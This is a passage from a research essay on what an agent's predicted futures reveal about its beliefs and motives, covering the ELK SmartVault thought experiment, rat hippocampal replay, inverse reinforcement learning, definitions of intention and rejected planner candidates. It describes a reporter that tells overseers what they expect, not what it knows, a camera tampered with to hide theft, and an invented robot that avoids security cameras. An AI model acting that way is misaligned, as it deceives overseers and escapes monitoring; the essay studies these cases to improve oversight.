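Even a perfectly accurate predicted frame can mislead a viewer, because it shows what a camera will record, which may differ from what will happen. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes in the camera's images and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record if the system took those actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos look good to them.

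Many possible plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another might let the thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. Both plans produce the same predicted video of a diamond on a pedestal.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" whether the camera has been tampered with, because it couldn't predict what the camera would show after tampering unless its computations somehow reflected the tampering. The predicted video leaves this out because it only has to match what the camera would show.

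More cameras might catch the thief, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera. They also think it would be unnecessarily dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. They would rather ask the system questions, so they imagine adding a "reporter" that shares the predictor's computations about what is going on and answers in words. The question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" has different true answers in the two cases, even though the frames are identical.

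A reporter that can express the difference in words may still give a false answer. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", puts what the predictor has worked out into words. Another, the "human simulator", works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer, so its words would add nothing to the video. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, in a case of tampering the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes". If people train the reporter only on questions they can answer correctly themselves, both kinds get every answer right, so the training gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

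The SmartVault is imaginary, but a camera image can leave out facts about the world even when there is no thief or clever plan. Suppose a robot with a decoder like DreamerV3's has pulled at a cup and found it glued to the table. Its latent state might well encode that the cup won't move, but the decoded frame would look the same as a frame of a loose cup.

### Rats that replay paths they avoid

The same picture of a flooded kitchen could show what one person dreads and what another is planning. Philosophers describe states such as believing, hoping and fearing as attitudes toward a content, and a picture can supply at most the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of John, who believes that Paris is north of London. He could also hope or fear that Paris is north of London, and the content would be the same.

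Experiments on rats provide a real example of this. The hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a certain spot. When a rat pauses, its place cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that matches a path through its surroundings. Neuroscientists call this replay and can decode the path from the firing. A decoded path is roughly comparable to a rendered future, since it turns an animal's internal activity into something people can look at.

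Wu and colleagues (2017) let rats explore a straight track with a dark half and a light half. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* describes the four trials that followed on the second day, separated by rests. In the first, the rats explored freely. In the second, they started in the light half and received two mild footshocks when they entered a shock zone. They could explore freely again in the last two trials, starting from the light half in the third and from the shock zone in the fourth.

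In the third trial, the rats tended to stay in the light. When they reached the boundary with the dark half, replay ran forward from where they stood to the shock zone. According to *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, these replays came immediately before the rats turned around. A person who saw only the decoded path would have expected the rat to run to the far end, and would probably have thought it wanted to.

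Carey, Tanaka and van der Meer (2019), in *Reward revaluation biases hippocampal replay content away from the preferred outcome*, found a mismatch between rats' choices and their replay in a task that involved no danger. The rats could choose between food and water on a T-shaped maze, and the researchers alternated which one they were deprived of. Their choices shifted toward whichever one they lacked, but their replay shifted toward the other. The replay bias was present even before the rats ran the maze that day.

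Neuroscientists disagree about why replay enters places that an animal avoids. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* treats the shock-zone result as evidence that replay retrieves memories to predict outcomes, and suggests that replay informs behavior without dictating it. The amygdala, a region involved in fear, may work alongside the hippocampus and supply the judgment that the place is bad. If so, the decoded path omits the part of the rat's reason that counted against going on.

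*A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* offers a simpler explanation. Wu and colleagues' rats had a lot of experience of the whole track before the shock, and at first they strongly preferred the dark half, so past experience may be enough to take replay there. In the model in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, replay doesn't track value. It favors striking events, whether rewards or punishments. So the same decoded path could reflect a warning, an old habit or a vivid memory.

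Replay often runs toward things that animals want. *Remembering rewarding futures* cites studies in which replayed paths led mostly to places with rewards, and *Long-Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* reports that replay during sleep favored larger rewards. A decoded path is therefore some evidence of what a rat wants. But to tell whether a particular path leads to something the rat wants, researchers also need to know what happened to the rat there, how hungry it is and what it does next.

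### What pictures convey better than words

Wittgenstein, whom people often quote against pictures, once remarked that ordinary language cannot describe the particular brown of his table. Nyíri counts some 1,300 diagrams in the papers Wittgenstein left behind, and argues that Wittgenstein wouldn't have used them to explain philosophical points if he had thought images mean nothing without a verbal interpretation.

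The laundry robot's video shows how close the basket will come to a vase on the hall table, even if nobody asked about the vase. Its verbal answer could leave that out, so an owner who wants to prevent accidents might learn more from the video than from a perfectly honest explanation.

Pictures also make some inferences unnecessary. Suppose someone fills in Shimojima's table from three sentences, each listing the functions of one printer. If the column for F2 is blank in all three rows, the table shows that none of the printers has that function, although no sentence mentioned it. Shimojima calls this a "free ride". Likewise, a robot's path drawn on a floor plan would show that the robot will block the bathroom door. In *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* (1995), Stenning and Oberlander trace this advantage to the same property that makes pictures bad at generality,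 which is that they settle more details and so leave fewer possibilities to think through.

Free rides from a generated video are less reliable than free rides from a table. The table is reliable because every pattern of circles corresponds to a possible combination of printers and functions, and the person filling it in copies true sentences. Video models can generate impossible scenes, such as the grippers with implausible fingers in the LIBERO tests. If a video shows the basket clearing the vase by an inch, that margin is only as reliable as the way the world model represents the basket's size.

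Viewers also draw conclusions from what someone chose to put in a picture. *Grice for graphics* (Oberlander) calls this "graphical implicature", after the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how people convey more than they literally say. If a friend sketches a route and includes one dog, we assume that the dog matters. But a robot's world model may include a dog in a frame just because the camera would see one, so a viewer who reads the frame like the friend's sketch may attribute reasons to the robot that it never had.

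### Do maps, arrows and captions turn pictures into language?

Engineers could add to the frames by crossing out the kitchen, drawing an arrow along the hall, showing two futures on a split screen or printing a caption underneath. A caption is language, and the other devices need rules that a viewer has to learn. An arrow can mean "goes to", "turns into", "causes" or "look here". Wittgenstein said that an arrow points only in the use that a living being makes of it. A split screen can show alternatives, events in two places at once, or before and after.

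One such rule lets a logic diagram leave a question open. The sentence "All A are B" doesn't specify whether there are any Bs that aren't A. With plain circles, a person has to draw the A circle inside the B circle or make the two coincide, and either drawing settles the question. Stenning and Oberlander describe a version in which the A circle goes inside the B circle and shading marks only the regions that can't be empty. The ring between the circles stays unshaded, so it may or may not contain anything, and one drawing covers both cases. They add that such conventions restore only some abstractions, and that a system of this kind isn't guaranteed to have a single diagram for every set of possibilities a person might want to express.

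A rule for reading shading is a convention, but that doesn't make it language-like. In *Thinking with maps* (2007), Elisabeth Camp complained that philosophers concentrate almost exclusively on language and neglect maps, charts and diagrams. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (2018), she argues that propositions have a structure that is digital, universal, asymmetrical and recursive. Roughly, they consist of distinct units, can combine ideas about any subject, have parts that play different roles, and can contain other propositions. She finds little evidence that maps have these features. A map's elements get their meaning from how they are arranged together, and no element governs the rest as "if" governs a sentence. She accepts that many maps still have a formal semantics and a logic.

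Camp's distinction suggests a mixed answer for rendered futures. A cross that negates the picture under it works much like the word "not" and can apply to any picture. An "if" would need a mark that joins two pictures and makes one depend on the other. To express "if someone is in the hall and the kitchen isn't free, I'll wait", the marks would also have to nest inside one another. A system of marks that can do all this turns the pictures into words in a sentence, even without written text.

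Other additions stay closer to maps. Engineers could color a floor plan by how heavily the robot's planner penalizes each place, with the kitchen dark red and the hall pale. The colors would show what the robot is avoiding without using grammar. The floor plan would still need a legend, since red might otherwise mean hot or crowded, and it wouldn't show whether the kitchen was penalized for the people in it or for its wet floor. A separate layer for each could show that, if the planner calculates the two penalties separately.

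## Why does one imagined future fit many motives?

Suppose the robot's owner has only a video of the route it chose, with no floor plan colored by penalty. She can see where the robot expected to go. But robots with very different priorities can choose the same route, and they would then render the same video.

### Two robots in one corridor

In an invented example, a robot has to cross a building by one of two corridors. The left one takes 60 seconds, keeps the robot 3 meters from people and has cameras along 20% of its length. The right one takes 40 seconds, passes within half a meter of people and has cameras along 90% of its length.

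The robot describes each corridor by three features: minus the time in tens of seconds, the clearance from people in meters, and minus the share of the route on camera. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

w·f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

Here f lists the features and w lists their weights, which represent the robot's priorities. A careful robot with weights (1, 1, 0) counts time and clearance from people but ignores cameras. A camera-avoiding robot with weights (1, 0, 3) counts time and cameras but ignores clearance.

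| Corridor | Features | Careful robot's score | Camera-avoiding robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (−6, 3, −0.2) | −3 | −6.6 |
| Right | (−4, 0.5, −0.9) | −3.5 | −6.7 |

Both robots go left. If they share a world model, they also render the same video, so a security guard who watches it can't tell which robot is coming.

The choice does reveal something. A robot that picks A over B must score A at least as high, so w·(f(A) − f(B)) is at least zero. For these corridors, that means

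−2w₁ + 2.5w₂ + 0.7w₃ ≥ 0

With the time weight w₁ set to 1, this rules out a robot that only wants to arrive quickly. But a clearance weight of 0.8 is enough by itself to send the robot left, and so is a camera weight of about 2.9. Countless combinations of the two would also send it left. Even a robot that prefers to be on camera, with weights (1, 2, −1), goes left.

A second video, showing the right-hand corridor, wouldn't identify the robot's motive, because the inequality already uses the features of both corridors. A third corridor helps more. Suppose a middle corridor takes 50 seconds, keeps the robot 3 meters from people and has cameras along 90% of its length, so its features are (−5, 3, −0.9). The careful robot scores it −2 and takes it, while the camera-avoiding robot scores it −7.7 and still takes the left-hand corridor.

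The middle corridor separates the two robots because it has the same clearance as the left one. A robot that still goes left takes 10 extra seconds to avoid cameras, unless it likes long trips. Its clearance weight could be almost anything, though, since a robot with weights (1, 5, 3) would also stay on the left. A robot that takes the middle corridor may still dislike cameras. With weights (1, 1, 1), it would score the middle −2.9 and the left −3.2, so it would take the middle.

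### What an observer can recover from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward from its behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the agent behaves optimally, and they described every reward that would make its behavior optimal. In lecture slides on the paper, Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition for a reward that depends only on the agent's current state s. The current reward is then the same whatever the agent does, so actions differ only in where they lead. If the agent takes action a₁, then for every other action a,

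Σ P(s′|s,a₁)V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)

where P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, V is the value of that state, and the sums run over all possible next states. This is the corridor inequality again, with one copy for every situation and every alternative. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the copies, since it makes both sides zero.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed behavior from other behavior, but that reward can be a strange one. If each corridor weight has to lie between −1 and 1, the weights that put left furthest ahead of right are (−1, 1, 1). A robot with these weights would like long trips, and neither robot in the example does.

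In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, as the corridor robots' rewards are. They accepted that their method might never recover the expert's reward, but it could still learn to perform nearly as well as the expert, judged by that unknown reward. That is enough to build a car that drives like a good driver, but not to explain why the driver slowed down.

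More data of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains ambiguous even with unlimited data. It assumes a finite set of states, all visible to the observer, and behavior that exactly matches the observer's model of it.

They found that an agent reveals more about its reward if it sometimes makes mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake, than if it always acts optimally. Suppose each robot chooses a corridor at random, with probability proportional to e raised to the power of that corridor's score. The careful robot then goes left on 62% of trips and the camera-avoiding robot on 52%, so a guard who watched enough trips could tell them apart. But a robot with weights (1, 0, 3.57) would also go left on 62% of trips, so the guard still couldn't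 tell from that record whether a robot was avoiding people or cameras.

One ambiguity that survives even unlimited data from such noisy agents is called potential shaping. It replaces a reward R₁ with

R₂(s,a,s′) = R₁(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount and Φ assigns any number we like to each state, except that it must be zero at states where the task ends. Suppose Φ is 10 in the lounge and 0 elsewhere. The robot now gains 10γ when it enters the lounge and loses 10 when it leaves a step later. Discounted by one step, that loss is worth 10γ, so it cancels the gain. Anyone who read R₂ would think that the robot loves the lounge, but it would visit no more often than under R₁.

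An agent's choices depend only on the differences between its actions' scores, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. If a change to the reward raises the score of every action in a state by the same amount, the agent's choices stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes conventions that economists and machine-learning researchers use to pick out a single reward. Researchers who use the same convention get the same answer, but that isn't evidence that the agent has that reward rather than another that fits its choices.

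Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits leads to the same result. If the guard only wants to predict which of the same two corridors a robot will take, he doesn't need to know its weights. But to learn what would have changed its choice, he has to consider a different situation, where the ambiguity can matter a lot.

Suppose pushing a door opens it half the time and jams it half the time. One robot gets a reward of 10 if the door opens and nothing if it jams, while another gets the reverse. A push earns each robot 5 on average, so they behave alike. Once someone repairs the door so that it always opens, a push earns the first robot 10 and the second nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment works differently from the old one, rewards that fit the old behavior can imply any expected reward. The proof assumes that the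 reward can depend on the action's outcome, as it does with the door.

### Where a view of the agent's predictions helps

An observer who sees only an agent's behavior may not know what the agent believes either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that pursues a known goal optimally and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have observed it. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and doctors now want to use it for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The AI's world model might predict that A will achieve its goal for 20% of these patients and B for 80%, or it might predict 80% for A and 40% for B. Both models match everything the doctors have seen, so the doctors can't know which treatment the AI will choose.

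They could find out by looking at the futures the AI imagines for patients on the second drug. Imagined futures can therefore reveal an AI's beliefs, which is an advantage over watching behavior alone, but its goals can remain unknown. The guard in the corridor example knows exactly what both robots expect and still can't tell them apart. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that we can work out what a dog believes about unattended food from its behavior because we already know it wants the food, whereas with language models we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs.

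### When the agent may be irrational

All these results assume that the agent pursues its reward well, or at least that the observer knows how the agent makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They considered machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. In their model, a "planner" turns a person's reward into behavior, and it includes all the person's biases and errors. They generously assumed that the observer already knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation.

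Even then, any reward fits the behavior, because some planner ignores that reward and does exactly what the person does. Another combination of reward and planner is harder to dismiss. If we flip the signs of the careful robot's weights to (−1, −1, 0) and have it always choose the corridor with the lowest score, it scores left 3 and right 3.5, so it goes left. When the middle corridor opens, it scores that one 2 and takes it. This robot is rewarded for being slow and close to people but always chooses the corridor that earns it the least reward, so no arrangement of corridors can distinguish it from the careful robot.

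An engineer can sometimes resolve this ambiguity in a machine by reading its planner, an option Armstrong and Mindermann didn't have with people. The code of a latent planner such as TD-MPC2 favors the action sequences with the highest predicted scores, which rules out the robot that seeks the lowest. Dreamer's policy is harder to check, because it doesn't compare scores when it acts, and its training may have gone wrong. In either case the engineer learns this from the code, since the video would be the same whichever scores the robot sought.

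### What the robot intended

Computer scientists haven't agreed on a formal definition of intention. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), Shoham and Leyton-Brown's book on multiagent systems calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell". In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition close to what we need here, because it picks out the outcomes that led an agent to choose one action over another. By this definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome.

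In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

To apply the test to a robot that went left, we make sure the right-hand corridor matches the left one in some respect and leave the rest of it unchanged. We then check whether right scores at least as well as left. The table adds a third robot, which scores corridors on time, clearance and cameras and also goes left.

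| What right is guaranteed to match | Careful robot (1, 1, 0) | Camera-avoiding robot (1, 0, 3) | Robot that counts all three (1, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.5 | −6.7 | −6.2 |
| Left's travel time | −5.5 | −8.7 | −8.2 |
| Left's clearance | **−1** | −6.7 | −3.7 |
| Left's camera share | −3.5 | **−4.6** | −4.1 |
| Left's clearance and camera share | −1 | −4.6 | **−1.6** |
| *Score of left, for comparison* | −3 | −6.6 | −3.6 |

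The careful robot intended the clearance, and the camera-avoiding robot intended to be on camera less. For the third robot, guaranteeing just one of these outcomes is not enough to pass the test, because the other still makes left the better choice. Ward and colleagues therefore let several outcomes count together, provided that no smaller group of them would pass. This condition excludes side effects, such as the newsletter that arrives when someone donates to charity. The third robot therefore intended both outcomes.

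In simplified notation, their condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y as under π]

where π is the policy the agent chose, π̂ is an alternative, U is its utility (the total it tries to maximize), E is the average over chance events, and Y is the group of outcomes. A further rule limits Y to the circumstances in which the choice made a difference. If the building is empty on Sundays, both corridors keep the robot equally clear of people, so on Sundays the careful robot doesn't intentionally cause its clearance.

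What the robot intends also depends on which alternatives we consider. When the careful robot takes the middle corridor rather than the right one, it intends the greater clearance. When it takes the middle corridor rather than the left one, which has the same clearance, it intends the shorter trip. This is Lipton's point about foils in a form we can calculate.

A video of the chosen future shows only the outcomes under π. To run the test, an observer also needs the agent's utility function, an alternative the agent could have chosen, and a causal model that predicts what else would change if someone fixed one outcome. Real agents may never have imagined the alternative in detail, and engineers may have to display the parts of the score separately before anyone can read them. The definition also doesn't separate ends from means. Under it, a robot intends to keep clear of people whether it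 does so because it values their comfort or because collisions slow it down.

### Testing intentions from the outside

Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that doesn't require the utility function. The observer fixes an outcome and watches to see whether the agent changes its behavior. If the owner clears everyone out of the right-hand corridor, so that it also offers 3 meters of clearance, the careful robot will switch to it and the camera-avoiding robot won't.

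They applied this version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. In one experiment, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The trained agent ran to the end, and anyone watching would have thought it wanted the coin. But when researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent kept running to the end. An agent that had trained with coins in many places stopped running to the end once it had the coin. On an ordinary level, with the coin at the end, a video of either agent's imagined future could show the same run to the coin.

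Their proof that the two versions agree assumes that the agent would choose the best policy after any change to its environment, and that it departs from the alternative only to gain something. Few learned systems are that reliable. It's also hard to fix one outcome without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues found that the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when asked, but refused when the request added that the user already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, or shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

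### Would more choices, or a preference for simple motives, settle it?

A long record of choices should narrow down an agent's possible motives more than one trip down a corridor does, and it can do so very quickly if the observer designs the choices. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an observer who can watch the agent in any environment needs only on the order of log(d/ε) environments, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

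The corridor example shows why so few choices are enough. Suppose we know that a robot's time weight is 1 and that its camera weight is between 0 and 10. We offer it two corridors with equal clearance, but the slower one takes 10 seconds longer and has 20 percentage points less of its length on camera. The robot takes the slower corridor only if its camera weight is at least 1/0.2 = 5. The camera-avoiding robot, whose weight is 3, takes the faster one. We then increase the difference in camera coverage to 40 points, which lowers the threshold to 2.5, and the robot takes the slower one. These two choices show that the weight is between 2.5 and 5. If each further choice also halves the range, it will be less than 0.01 wide after ten choices in total.

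This largely answers the worry for a robot with a fixed list of known features, stable weights and a planner that reliably picks the option with the best score. But a thousand ordinary trips past the same two corridors would only give us the same inequality a thousand times. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioral experiments can't identify a goal even in principle unless the observer sees everything relevant and can design environments, and the agent maximizes its utility perfectly, including in environments new to it. The list of features also has to be right. If the building's cameras all come with bright lights, a robot that avoids bright light will pass every test for avoiding cameras.

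*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tried to infer the motives and moral outlooks of language-model agents from their actions. Agents driven by wealth consistently put resources first, but moral outlooks were harder to infer. Accuracy averaged 43.0% for agents with evil outlooks and 30.5% for those with good ones. An agent that helped another might have done so out of altruism, to earn a favor in return or to build a coalition.

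Preferring simple motives is of limited help. The careful robot and the camera-avoiding robot each take two features into account, so neither is clearly simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a more general rule, which favors the planner and reward that together take the shortest computer program to describe. But some of the shortest programs give explanations that make no sense, such as an agent that gets a reward for doing exactly what it does. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the rule can't distinguish a robot that wants to keep clear of people from one that wants the opposite and always fails. They conjecture that sensible accounts of people take longer programs than the absurd ones, and support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are.

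They conclude that we need assumptions about which motives are sensible in order to infer motives at all, and that people must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. For a machine, the obvious assumption is that it values what its designers rewarded. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is a reason to test that assumption before relying on it.

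## Can the futures an agent rejected be recovered?

We can learn more about a robot's motives if we know which corridors it rejected as well as which one it took, but a video of the chosen future omits the rejected ones. Some agents, such as Dreamer, don't look ahead when they play, so they have no rejected futures to recover. In other systems, the alternatives might be recoverable from a planner's list of candidates, the reasoning of an agent trained to explore several options, or the half-finished output of a video generator.

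### The candidates in a planner's log

An engineer could save every candidate action sequence that a planner such as TD-MPC2 generates, along with its predicted latent states and score. With a separately trained decoder, she could also watch the rejected futures. The log would show which sequences the planner compared and how much higher the winning sequence scored.

Most of these candidates don't resemble the options a person weighs. Suppose a robot arm takes a red cup, and its owner asks why it didn't take the blue one. The planner drew its first candidates at random, so many of them swing the arm through empty air. It drew later candidates from near the best earlier ones, so most of those reach for the red cup a little higher or lower. If no candidate reached the blue cup, the planner never considered that option and so can't have rejected it. If one candidate reached the blue cup but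 knocked it over, its low score doesn't show how a good grasp of that cup would have scored. The engineer could write a candidate with a good grasp and have the planner score it, but that would be a new experiment, not a record of the decision.

*Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a robot could gain by choosing better among its sampled futures. (This is not the team behind Fast-WAM.) The researchers used Cosmos Policy, a WAM that outputs a short action sequence, an image of the predicted result and an estimate of its value. Running the model again with different random noise produces another candidate. The researchers saved 48 moments from simulated kitchen tasks and drew 16 candidates at each. They then reset the simulator to the same moment to try each candidate, and let the same policy finish the task each time. This showed how the candidates the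 robot would have rejected turned out, which nobody can observe in a real kitchen.

Picking a candidate at random led to success 68.9% of the time. An "oracle" that knew the outcomes in advance, and picked a successful candidate whenever there was one, reached 79.2%. The gap depends only on "mixed" decisions, at which some candidates succeed and others fail:

gain = (1/N) Σ (1 − q)

Here N is the number of decisions, q is the share of candidates that succeed at a mixed decision, and the sum runs over the mixed decisions. Only 6 of the 48 decisions were mixed, and on average 17.7% of their candidates succeeded, so the gain is (6/48) × (1 − 0.177) ≈ 0.103, or 10.3 percentage points. At the other 42 decisions, the robot's choice made no difference to success, because all 16 candidates succeeded at 32 of them and all 16 failed at 10.

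The researchers then used three scores to choose among the candidates. Choosing by the model's own value estimate succeeded 66.7% of the time, by the similarity between the predicted image and the current one 68.8%, and by a vision-language model's judgment of whether the predicted image showed progress 66.7%. None beat random choice. At the six mixed decisions, using the similarity score led to one successful choice and using the others led to none. Random choice would have led to about one, so there are too few cases to call the scores worse than chance. In a second experiment, with 64 moments spread across whole tasks, the success rate was 50.2% for random choice, 51.6% for the value estimate and 59.4% for the oracle. The value estimate's small lead over random choice could easily be luck.

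If the robot picks by value estimate, a low estimate explains why a candidate lost, even if the estimate is a bad guide to success. But an observer can't conclude that the losing candidate would have gone badly. Watching its predicted images wouldn't help much either, because the images predicted at a decision differed by only 0.60% on average, measured pixel by pixel. Yuan and colleagues also tried keeping only the candidates whose movements differed most, but the oracle did no better with these than with the first few on the list. Candidates can involve visibly different movements and still not differ in any way that matters to the owner.

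Some candidates lose only because they come later in a list. In tests where the robot chose among four candidates as it worked, two of the scores based on a vision-language model were the same for all four in 60.4% and 79.1% of decisions, respectively. In those cases, the robot took the first candidate on the list.

Other futures are rejected for reasons that have little to do with the task. Zhao, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Verification*, ranked predicted futures by whether the views from the robot's main camera and its wrist camera fit together as one 3D scene. With eight candidates, this raised Cosmos Policy's success rate on kitchen tasks from 66.3% to 68.4%. A future rejected this way may show the robot doing exactly the right thing, because inconsistent geometry is a reason to distrust the prediction rather than an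 objection to the outcome it shows.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for spurious winners, defined as futures that scored much better than another that looked almost identical. These made up 7% of selections with two candidates and 32% with sixteen. Adding candidates gives an observer more rejected futures to study, but more of them may have lost because of noise in the scorer.

### An agent that draws the moves it rejects

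*Train an Imaginative Agent* (October 2026) describes a system called Agima that works much more like a person weighing options. A single model proposes an action in text, generates an image of the expected result, and then assesses it in writing. The image becomes input to the steps that follow. One of its tasks is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner is stuck for good.

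The researchers first trained the model to imitate examples in several formats. In a linear rollout, the model alternates actions and predicted images along one plan. In counterfactual branching, it pauses partway through the plan, imagines a different move, rejects it and returns to the plan. In forward thinking, it imagines two longer plans and compares them before acting.

Imagining even one plan helped a lot. After training on puzzles with two boxes, the model solved 40% of four-box puzzles while seeing the real board only once every five moves. A version trained to output actions without images solved 2%. When the researchers replaced the imagined images with gray ones, success fell to 1%, so the model was relying on its images.

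Considering alternatives helped on only some tests. The table shows success rates when the model saw the real board only at the start. "Deadlock" puzzles contain moves that prove fatal only later, and "fork" puzzles offer several moves, some of which lead to dead ends.

| Test | Linear rollout | Branching | Forward thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock, 2 boxes | 22% | 30% | 60% |
| Deadlock, 3 boxes | 39% | 39% | 48% |
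| Deadlock, 4 boxes | 27% | 32% | 24% |
| Fork, 2 boxes | 87% | 84% | 93% |
| Fork, 3 boxes | 34% | 39% | 46% |
| Fork, 4 boxes | 22% | 32% | 22% |

Each Sokoban test had 100 puzzles, so differences of a few points may be chance. The gains were more consistent in a version of Pacman where going for the nearer food first always loses the game. On a small grid with four pieces of food, forward thinking raised success from 22% to 54%. In one game, the linear model went for the nearer food because the ghost was still far away, and the ghost later trapped it. The forward-thinking model imagined collecting the food in both orders and chose the order in which it survived. An observer can see from the rejected plan what the model expected to happen if it took the nearer food first, and so why it didn't.

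The training examples are a reason for caution, though. To make the branching examples, the researchers took an expert's solution and used a solver to find points where another push would make the puzzle unsolvable. They inserted that push, an image of its result and a rejection, then continued with the expert's solution. Every branch the model learned from was therefore a mistake followed by its rejection. A model could learn to imitate this by choosing a move first and then adding a bad one to reject. The rejected push would look like an option the model had considered, but it would have played no part in the choice.

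The gray-image test doesn't rule this out, because it used linear rollouts, which have no rejected branches. A more direct test would change only the image in a rejected branch, so that the push that traps the box appears to leave it free. If the model then made that push, the stuck box would have been its reason for rejecting the push before.

In the forward-thinking examples, both plans solved the puzzle in 79% of the Sokoban comparisons, and the shorter one was chosen. So a rejected plan may have lost only because it was longer, which an observer can check by counting moves.

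The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for solving puzzles. Before this stage, the forward-thinking model produced a second plan in 76–83% of episodes across four sets of test puzzles, often without having judged the first one a failure. After 200 training steps, it did so in only 22–37% of episodes, and only when it had judged that the first plan would fail. When the researchers carried out the rejected first plans from the original position, 95.5–100% of them failed.

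This is good evidence that the rejections reflect real properties of the plans. The model's approval of a plan is less reliable, since the model solved only 41% of the puzzles overall. Earlier in training, it predicted that one plan would get every box to its target in nine moves, but the plan failed.

The same training also made rejected plans rarer in the record. The model stopped looking once it had a plan it expected to work, so most episodes contained no alternative. When there was one, the model had rejected it for failing to solve the puzzle, before coming up with the plan it chose. In those episodes, the failure explains why the model chose the second plan over the first, but the model had no reason for choosing it over a third plan because it never considered one.

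### Candidates in an unfinished video

Video generators might contain alternatives that nobody trained them to write down. Diffusion models produce video by denoising, as many joint robot models do. At any step, the working version of the video is a mixture:

xₛ = (1 − s)x₀ + s·x₁

Here x₀ is the finished video in latent form, x₁ is pure noise, and s falls from 1 to 0 as the video takes shape. Like the video network in Simple-WAM, this one predicts v, the difference x₁ − x₀ between the noise and the finished video. Subtracting s times this prediction from the mixture gives an estimate of the finished video:

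x̂₀ = xₛ − s·v

If the prediction were perfect, the noise would cancel and leave exactly x₀. For example, suppose a number in the finished video should be 0.2, the noise there is 1.0, and s is 0.75. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.8, the difference v is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the estimate is 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.2. In practice the early predictions are rough, so the model moves a small way toward its estimate and then predicts again.

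Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, decoded these estimates into images at each step. In a video of a robot crossing a maze, the early images showed the robot on both the upper and the lower route, and the robot on the upper route gradually faded. A plant that the model had to move onto a shelf appeared at first to be heading for four different levels. The researchers inspected 200 examples by hand and found several candidates, or several overlapping versions of an object, in 72% of them.

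The researchers argue that the model reasons across denoising steps rather than from one frame to the next. To test this, they replaced the whole video with noise at a single step, which cut the model's score on a reasoning benchmark from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing a single frame with noise at every step lowered the score much less. The network processes all the frames together, so it can use the intact frames to repair the damaged one. But, as the researchers acknowledge, noise at one step destroys far more information than noise in one frame, so the comparison doesn't show that the model was choosing between candidates at that step.

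The two routes in the maze could simply be an average of the likely futures, like the blend of two grasps in the mug example. Suppose one pixel is white (1) if the robot takes the upper route and black (−1) if it takes the lower one. The network's best estimate is then

w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−1) = 2w − 1

where w is the probability of the upper route, given the noisy pixel so far. If both routes are equally likely at the start, w is 0.5 and the estimate is 0, a gray pixel that shows both routes faintly. An ideal denoiser will then turn the pixel white if its starting noise was above zero and black if it was below. The lower route fades in half of all runs, but only because of the noise.

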